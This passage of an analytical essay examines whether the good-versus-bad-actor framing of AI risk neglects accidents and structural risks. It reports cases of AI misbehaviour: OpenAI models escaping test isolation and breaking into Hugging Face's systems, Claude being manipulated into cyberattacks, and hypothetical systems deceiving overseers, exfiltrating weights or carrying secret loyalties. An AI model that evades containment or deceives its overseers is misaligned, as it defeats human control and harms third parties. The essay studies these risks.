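# Good actors, bad actors and structural risks from AI

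## What the good actor versus bad actor framing claims

The good actor versus bad actor framing is the view that the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from ill-intentioned people or states, and that the way to reduce those risks is to keep powerful AI away from them and with trustworthy people, companies and countries. This way of thinking is older than AI. Police forces, export-control offices and computer-security teams all begin by asking who the adversary is. In AI policy, it applies to questions of who may buy advanced chips, who may use a model that can break into computer networks, and who may hold a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

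The framing is appealing partly because many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. Since the tool is the same in both cases, the obvious place to look for a difference is the person using it.

Critics answer that serious harm also arises when nobody intends it. A careful company can run a system that fails, or one that pursues goals its developer never intended. Competition can push well-meaning companies to rush, and many small, reasonable decisions to hand work to machines can add up to a society that nobody chose. Critics usually object that talk of good and bad actors obscures these risks. Whether the objection is fair depends on what the framing's proponents are committed to, which few of them spell out.

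### Three claims

Taken apart, the framing consists of three claims:

1. Serious harm from AI comes mainly from people, groups or states that intend it.
2. Companies and governments can reliably sort actors by their intentions.
3. Safety therefore consists in denying capabilities to the ill-intentioned and entrusting them to the well-intentioned.

The case for restricting dangerous capabilities to trustworthy actors assumes that malicious people cause most serious harm and that they can be reliably identified. If most serious harm had unintended causes, even identifying every malicious person would leave most of it in place. Even if malicious people were the main danger, restrictions would stop the wrong people if nobody could reliably tell who was malicious. The argument also assumes that well-intentioned actors will not do serious harm with a dangerous capability. But good intentions are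 only one part of being trustworthy. An actor, like a surgeon, must also be competent enough and free enough from pressure to act well.

OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme of identity checks meant to leave stronger hacking-related capabilities "in the right hands". OpenAI acknowledged that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone about to patch it or someone about to attack it, and that earlier restrictions had got in the way of honest work. It responded by checking more closely who was making the request. By April, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the programme was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Access to riskier capabilities would depend on stronger verification,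 "clearer signals of intent" and better visibility into what users did. People in the highest tiers could use a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

Anthropic, a rival developer, restricted access much more tightly. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), it gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model because it thought the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for wide release.

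So both companies accepted that some users are more trustworthy than others, but they disagreed about how many anyone could safely vouch for. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access, twenty of them mean harm, and the check gets 95% of cases right in each group. It would admit one of the twenty and turn away about 500 honest applicants. Whether that is a good result depends on the capability. Society can probably absorb one more criminal with a better tool for finding software bugs, but perhaps not one more person who can make a pandemic pathogen. A check on applicants also cannot catch users who later decide to do harm, lose a password or take orders from somebody else.

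The same reasoning extends to countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies should form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. He warns that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could be the ultimate tool of autocracy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the White House called the risks in American frontier models a likely preview of "what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Although the risks already exist in American models, the passage focuses on who will have such models next.

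None of these is purely an example of the framing, though. The White House plan also provides for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Amodei doubts that governments or companies can safely be entrusted fully with AI, and wants compulsory outside tests to cover loss of control over AI systems as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "putting advanced AI into defenders' hands" but also describes an incident at OpenAI itself. During internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards turned down so that testers could see the full risk, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have isolated them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and, without being told to target it, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

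The three claims describe a tendency that is most visible when someone has to decide who gets access to what. Treating them as anyone's complete view would be a straw man.

### Other sources of harm

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues divide the ways AI can do harm into four areas, partly according to "which actor, if any, has bad intent". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work.) They group harms this way because those that share such a feature tend to respond to similar countermeasures.

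In **misuse**, a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In **misalignment**, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that pass human checks even though it has information showing they are wrong. **Mistakes** are harms that the system causes unknowingly, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. **Structural risks** come from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, so changing only one of them would not have prevented the harm.

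Only misuse fits the claim about ill-intentioned people as it stands. Misalignment also fits if a machine can count as a bad actor, and *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. The other two areas involve no bad actor.

Shah and colleagues pursue only the two of their four areas that involve an adversary. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should keep most of them from becoming severe. They set structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. Both reasons make sense in a developer's technical plan. A government that adopted the plan as its own list of priorities would also leave out structural risks, but it would lack the developer's reason for doing so, because building institutions is a government's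 job.

The definition of misuse has a smaller gap. It requires the user to act against the developer's wishes, so it would not cover a developer that deliberately used its own system to harm the public. This would not count as misalignment either, because the system would be doing what its developer wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm on purpose. This definition includes developers, so it is better for testing a view that divides the world into trustworthy and untrustworthy actors.

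Bengio and colleagues use three categories where Google DeepMind has four: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The malfunctions category covers both mistakes and misalignment, from fabricated information to scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. The difference matters because calling a system that deceives its overseers a malfunction rather than an adversary may affect whether people turn first to better testing or to security measures.

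The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for risks that arise from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and its chapter on them covers jobs and people's capacity to make their own choices. (The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) Systemic risks in the report's sense are similar to structural risks but not the same. For instance, the report treats pressure to put speed ahead of caution mainly as an obstacle to managing risks, while a writer on structural risk would call it a source of them.

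Both documents warn that their categories overlap and are incomplete. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, which is both misuse and misalignment. The survey by Bengio and colleagues classes manipulation as malicious use because criminals and propagandists practise it, but the same discussion covers companion apps and similar products that developers have tuned to hold people's attention. Some of these products foster psychological dependence, which can happen without anyone intending to harm users.

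### Threat models

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, how, and with what means. For misuse, Shah and colleagues ask which capabilities a system has, what kinds of hostile people there might be, and what they would do with those capabilities. The answers give a set of plausible pathways to severe harm, with an estimate of the damage from each. The developer uses these pathways to work out which capabilities matter, then tests the system for them. If the system does badly on the tests, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible and that burdensome restrictions are unnecessary.

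Threat modelling does not require a bad actor. Bengio and colleagues define it to include the ways a system could be exploited or misused, or could "otherwise cause harm". For example, a hacker could cause a blackout by using an AI system to break into a grid's control network. A threat model for this would list the hacker's skills, their access to a capable model and the network's defences. A blackout could also happen because the grid operator's own AI agent overloads a line that needs maintenance. A threat model for that would cover which maintenance records the agent can see, who checks its actions before they take effect, and how far the failure of a single line spreads.

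Vetting users might prevent the hacker's blackout but not the grid operator's, because the operator is an honest firm with a legitimate need and would pass the vetting. Anyone who assumes that the "who" in a threat model must be an enemy will leave the operator out.

### What "obscures" could mean

Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, as Bengio and colleagues report, and access controls presumably stop some of them. But a list of such dangers can be accurate and still mislead people who take it to be complete. If a fire brigade investigated only suspected arson, each of its reports could be accurate, yet after some years its files would show arson behind nearly every fire it had explained. The town would spend its money on locks and patrols, and bad wiring would keep causing house fires.

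People tracing the causes of a harm may also stop too early once they find someone who intended it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. The terrorist would deserve the blame, but the attack might also have depended on a developer that tested too little or an agency that missed a warning. Either of those would probably have been easier to change than the terrorist's mind, so identifying who is to blame doesn't necessarily show the easiest way to prevent an attack.

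Still, no framing covers everything. The forum post *alignment is not all you need* makes a similar complaint about people who think mainly about aligning AI systems, saying that their focus "can obscure big challenges", including the pressure on responsible actors to keep up with less careful rivals. An omission counts against a framing only if correcting it would change what somebody does. The charge that the good actor versus bad actor framing obscures other risks therefore raises three questions: whether it leaves out important causes, whether it draws attention away from them, and whether it produces worse policy. Each question needs different evidence, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

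A critic who says the framing leaves out important causes needs examples of serious harm, past or plausible, that nobody intended and that keeping AI from malicious people would not have prevented. The organisations that the framing treats as safe are among the most likely places to find them. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an expert brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

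Attention is harder to measure, because people can know about a cause and still neglect it. One sign of neglect would be a conclusion about AI risk in general that rests on an argument about misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* has a summary claiming roughly that society can keep "emerging risks" in general under control if safeguards, governance and security practices keep pace with the technology. A headline and a summary are weak evidence, and budgets, laws and testing programmes would be better. Attention to one danger also doesn't have to reduce attention to another. Shah and colleagues point out that monitoring and access control can also limit the damage from a misaligned system, so alarm about hackers may lead to some protection against misalignment.

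An incomplete picture of AI risk can still lead to good rules if it picks out the part of the problem that governments can act on, even when a complete picture would leave them with no idea where to begin. But a remedy for one kind of harm can make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay that imagines a bad outcome and asks what could have led to it, raises this worry about measures that tighten control, such as restricting frontier models to governments or trusted parties. This restriction would make the models harder for terrorists to get, but it would also give more power to whoever counts as trusted and leave fewer outsiders able to notice their mistakes.

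## The case for putting malicious actors first

In February 2017, a workshop at the University of Oxford brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism to discuss how people might use AI to do harm on purpose. It led a year later to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They thought researchers had neglected the subject. Earlier work on AI's social effects had paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias.

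*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would increase the number of people who could carry out a given attack, how often they could do it, and how many targets were worth attacking. Its main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a victim while posing as a friend or colleague. A convincing message requires research into the victim's life and contacts, so attackers had to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and a convincing one to a few. An AI system that does the research and writing removes much of that tradeoff. The attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. AI could also make people more willing to attack, since it lets them stay anonymous and keep their distance from the people they hurt.

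Brundage and colleagues left harms that arise between people who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, outside their scope, though they called these threats "real, important, and urgent." So the best-known early case for putting malicious actors first doesn't claim that they cause most of the harm. A good argument for this priority has to show that malicious actors deserve more attention than their share of past harm would suggest.

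### Adversaries adapt

Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. An honest user will probably never come across that input, so engineers with other faults to fix might reasonably leave this one alone. But an attacker who finds the input can use it every day, so the fault's rarity protects people only if nobody is looking for it.

Backups are also less useful against attackers than against accidents. If a pump and its spare each fail independently on 1% of days, both will fail on about one day in 10,000. An attacker who wants to stop the water will disable both on the same day. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI, in which a single attack could make many robots fail at once because they run identical software. Accidents can also disable a system and its backup together, for instance when both depend on the same power supply, so the difference is one of degree.

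Attackers also respond to defences. In one of the 2018 report's imagined scenarios, automated tools for finding software flaws first make large companies safer, and then criminal gangs get hold of them. Up-to-date computers mostly resist the gangs' malware, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people pay a ransom of 300 euros. The countermeasures that stop the epidemic also do harm that nobody intended, disabling millions more devices and causing outages in heating and lighting.

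Defenders who plan for average conditions will underestimate an adversary, which is a good reason to worry about malicious people even when there are few of them. There is also reason to doubt that anyone can keep them out for long, because someone turned away by one AI company can try another, use a stolen account or download a model with freely available weights.

### When a few people are enough

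In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal can set off a nuclear explosion. Governments could try to ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but others would rediscover the method and some people would have hidden their materials. Bostrom expects that many cities would be lost to nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

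Almost everyone in this imagined world is as peaceful as people are now. The danger comes from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Today such people can do only limited damage. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology they, or one of the other dangers he describes, will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world becomes far better at policing and at international cooperation. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

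The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. If the same people could make a germ in that year that would kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The same reasoning applies to a dangerous AI capability. Suppose a million people have access to it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. On average, there will be one attempt a year. The chance that nobody tries is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 63%. If only 100,000 people have access, that chance falls to about 9.5%. In general, if *n* people have access and each makes an attempt with probability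 *p*, the chance of at least one attempt is roughly 1 − e^(−*np*).

| People with access | Average attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Cutting access from 100 million people to 10 million makes attempts ten times rarer but hardly changes the chance that somebody will try. That is still a large improvement if the capability mostly helps criminals steal data, because fewer thefts mean less harm. But it is almost no improvement when one attempt could start a pandemic, and access would have to be limited to a much smaller group.

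These figures assume that a restriction removes would-be attackers in the same proportion as other users, but attackers may be more persistent. If access falls from a million people to 100,000 but half of the attackers who lose it find another way in, the average falls only to 0.55 attempts a year, and the chance of at least one attempt to about 42%. Some attempts also fail. If only one in ten succeeded, the chance of a successful attack with a million users would be about 9.5%, the same reduction as cutting access tenfold. Better defences can therefore reduce the risk as much as tighter access, without excluding honest users.

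Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would also help, but less than one might expect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this "apocalyptic residual", which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows whether it would take one of them or several thousand to devastate civilisation with a technology that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would then help only if the number needed lay between those two figures, and would cut the risk by about 8%. Bostrom's own rough estimate is 5% or 10%.

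But "easy nukes", which Bostrom calls Type-1, is only one of the four types of vulnerability he describes, and the only one that depends on people with such unusual motives. In Type-2a, or "safe first strike", powerful actors such as states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction, perhaps because whichever side launched its missiles first would survive. In Type-2b, or "worse global warming", many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. In Type-0, or "surprising strangelets", people go ahead with a technology that seems worth the risk but has a hidden danger. The name comes from the remote possibility that a physics experiment could turn the Earth into "strange matter". Bostrom gives the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as a real miscalculation on a smaller scale. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because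 they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

Bostrom points out that a handful of actors being able to launch a nuclear first strike wouldn't be so alarming if only one actor in a million would choose to do it. It becomes alarming when ordinary motives, such as fear of the other side, favour launching. His paper therefore supports putting malicious people first when a technology is both highly destructive and widely available, but looking at states' incentives instead when only a few states can use it.

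### Intent and the law

An attacker usually has to take several steps, and each gives others a chance to intervene. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this sequence the Misuse Chain. The attacker acquires the necessary capabilities and uses them, the misuse causes harm, and others can respond. Someone who uses AI to design a poison still needs ingredients, and export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention already restrict many of those. If a developer can trace a fraudulent message to the user who generated it, police with a warrant can find that person, and the prospect of arrest may deter others.

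Probably the strongest practical reason to treat malicious actors separately is that the threat of punishment can deter them. A person who intends harm knows what they are doing and can decide to stop. The prospect of arrest would not have led the scientists to correct the Castle Bravo calculation, because they didn't know it was wrong. Liability for negligence can prevent some accidents, but only by encouraging people to take more care about harms they could have foreseen.

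Deterrence is weakest against the people who would be most dangerous. The risk of prison can deter a thief, who wants to enjoy the money. Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because members of the apocalyptic residual don't care enough about what happens to them. The remaining options are to keep the capability from them or to stop them in the act. To show how far the second option might have to go, he imagines a society in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI systems monitor the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, though he accepts that any final judgement would have to consider them.

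In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier, and warns about relying too much on governance. Whether Bostrom's argument justifies drastic measures depends largely on which of them is right, since constant surveillance is a heavy burden to accept for protection against a weapon that might never exist.

### What attackers have done with AI

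In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had manipulated its model Claude into breaking into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Claude carried out the intrusions itself "with minimal human oversight", rather than only giving advice. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* adds that Anthropic called the group Chinese and state-sponsored, counted 30 targets around the world, and put AI's share of the work at 80–90%. Security experts were sceptical of that share. The share matters because a group can attack many more targets with the same staff if AI does nearly all the work than if it only assists.

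More recent cases involve people with fewer resources. One attacker used AI agents to steal emergency dispatch records from Taipei and collect data from organisations in three countries, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). Another reportedly broke into more than 100 company websites, at a cost of $50 according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff* (2026). Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026).

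The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of such attacks and grades the evidence that AI played a part. It lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It grades 146 of these 289 as confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said, with evidence, that the attacker used AI. AI did some of the attacking itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

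This is roughly what Brundage and colleagues predicted. But the site counts reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. The tally also doesn't show that malicious people do more harm than accidents. To show that, someone would have to count accidents the same way and estimate the damage from both.

### Where skill still matters

A few malicious people could do the most damage in biology, where the evidence points to a smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone and without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other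 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main test was whether participants could complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

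AI may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group also reached that step.

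The results of computer-based tests are much more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potentially dangerous uses. The two studies probably differ partly because laboratory work requires hands-on skills, such as keeping cells free from contamination, which people learn more easily by watching than by reading. But the AI models in the laboratory trial also often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences or ingredients, and better models may fix those errors sooner than they can teach hands-on skills.

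In the access arithmetic, a 1.4-fold rise in the success rate increases the expected number of successful attacks as much as a 1.4-fold rise in the number of people with access. That is worrying, but far from "easy nukes". The trial also left out the obstacles of buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would face. But the models it used are now more than a year old, so it is more useful as a baseline than as an estimate of what a novice could do with AI today.

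### Making a model worse at hacking

A developer cannot vet users once it has published a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that its release would not extend what freely available models could do.

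Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, had found even K3 better at such work than the most capable open-weight model of June 2026.

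An attacker can also choose a different model. Constantin notes that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%. Without the cuts, Kimi would have become the better free tool for this kind of hacking. The cuts kept DeepSeek's model ahead, which lowered the best score available to an attacker choosing between the two from 90.5% to 85.7%. Moonshot met its own goal, but the public gained about half as much protection as the drop in Kimi's score suggests.

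The cuts applied to everyone, including honest engineers who look for flaws to fix them. So a developer can take malicious users seriously without believing that it can identify them.

### Whether anyone can sort the good from the bad

Malicious actors adapt when a developer or government tries to identify them. Suppose again that a check catches 95% of applicants who mean harm. If twenty such people each apply once, about one will get in. But anyone the check turns away can reapply under another name, and if each try is independent, ten tries give a 40% chance of getting in, so about eight of the twenty would eventually succeed. Honest applicants whom the check wrongly rejects will probably give up.

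Intentions also change, and access to AI may change them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI much more advanced than today's to seize control of a state. They think the most likely culprits are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person seizes much more power than they first wanted, and many people might consider a coup only if they had an easy opportunity. A background check on such a person five years earlier would find nothing, because they would not yet have intended a coup.

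Coups have always needed helpers. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. First, a leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. For example, an army rushing to buy robots might accept ones trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Second, the chief executive of an AI company could order its current systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones, until the armed forces were using such systems without knowing it. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

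This argument is based on scenarios and includes no claim about how many leaders would attempt such a thing. The number is probably not negligible, since there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, although few happened in mature democracies.

Restricting access to an AI capability can keep it from malicious people such as terrorists, but it also leaves fewer people with the capability. If only one person has it, nobody can stop that person from misusing it. Davidson and colleagues recommend a level of access between these extremes, depending on the capability. They think several government bodies should oversee military AI, for instance, while AI that is good at strategy should usually be widely available. The forum post *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* raises the concern about exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first gave to only about 40 organisations.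 Sharing a model among 40 organisations that can watch one another is much safer in this respect than giving it to one, provided that they all have the same access as the company's own leaders.

Defenders of the good actor versus bad actor framing can accept nearly all of this. A chief executive who plots a coup is a malicious actor, even if he has passed every background check. Davidson and colleagues also propose the kind of remedies that security specialists use against enemies, including audits for secret loyalties, records of who uses a model and for what, and security measures that hold even against a company's most senior executives. But the defenders have to give up the idea that everyone else can safely hand the capability to a fixed group of trustworthy people, and accept that safety depends less on choosing the right people than on making sure they can stop one another.

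A harder case is someone who seizes power because they believe a catastrophe will follow if they don't, one of the possible motives Davidson and colleagues list. Such a person would see themselves as the good actor. The defenders can reply that criminal law distinguishes intent from motive. A man who robs a bank to pay for his daughter's operation still intends to rob the bank. A coup is deliberate whatever the reason for it, so it counts as misuse. But this reply works only if the act was deliberate and wrongful. If the defenders also called an engineer a bad actor for overlooking a fault, simply because the fault did harm, their view would become true by definition and no longer help anyone decide whom to keep away from a dangerous capability.

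## Accidents: how careful people and organisations cause harm

An engineer who means no harm can overlook a fault that kills someone. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying how this happens in nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft and ships. They disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters, but most think that looking for a bad person is a poor way to explain one.

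### Can a well-run organisation prevent disasters?

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. A gauge made it look as if there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the reactor core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the operators, though easy to blame afterwards, had almost no chance of understanding the problem in time.

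In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such disasters to two properties combined. **Interactive complexity** means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. **Tight coupling** means that there is no slack between steps, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in room bookings can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, many health care organisations are complex enough to meet Perrow's definition, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

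When a system has both properties, small failures that would be harmless separately will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. On this view, the people who choose to build such systems are the most open to blame. Perrow thought societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

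A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets among fuel and explosives. In these "high-reliability organisations", leaders put safety first and more than one person checked each critical step. On the carriers, even junior sailors could stop a landing. The organisations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. When a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, officers sent the airborne planes to land elsewhere, and the next day they commended him.

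The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they looked like a success for high-reliability theory. The United States had kept thousands of them for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. If Perrow was right, the records should still contain serious near-misses, some caused by the safety measures.

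Sagan found many near-accidents involving nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin triggered the wrong alarm, which was the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

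The crash of a B-52 near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 is better evidence for Perrow's claim about safety devices. The air force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar there so that, if headquarters lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed. One of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles away. If it had hit the base, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as it expected to in a Soviet attack.

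Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, and that the officer in the car was the kind of backup the theory recommends. But avoiding the worst outcome doesn't show how narrowly it was avoided, and Sagan found that the military often explained incidents away rather than learning from them. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it is hard to refute. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for 40 years without a disaster, a believer can always say the disaster has yet to come.

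### How ordinary work becomes dangerous

Neither theory explains how competent people come to accept a risk that looks outrageous afterwards. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines this question. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals, which the design did not allow for. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and treated that amount as normal from then on. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

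Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving around inside three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload is unbearable beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers push people away from bankruptcy, and people move away from exhausting work on their own. Both movements bring them closer to the safety boundary, which they may be unable to see until they cross it.

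Suppose skipping a check leads to an injury once in 1,000 times. A worker who skips it 500 times still has a 61% chance of never seeing anyone hurt, and gets home earlier every day. The worker will probably conclude from experience that the check is pointless. Having several layers of protection can make this worse, because a worker who neglects one layer usually sees no effect while the others hold. Rasmussen thought that in such a workplace, if one person's slip hadn't set off an accident, somebody else's soon would have.

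Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, attacks what he calls the "bad apple" theory, the belief that a system would be safe if not for a few unreliable people in it. In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, he argues that people generally do what makes sense to them at the time, given what they know and what their employers want from them. An investigator who knows the outcome sees warnings that were much less obvious beforehand. Firing the person who made a mistake puts somebody else in the same position and teaches everyone to hide their mistakes.

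Still, some individuals cause more harm than others. Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims. Some of that may reflect riskier specialties, but hospitals would be foolish to ignore the pattern. A sensible test is whether another qualified person in the same circumstances would probably have done the same. If so, removing the individual will achieve little.

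### What carries over to AI

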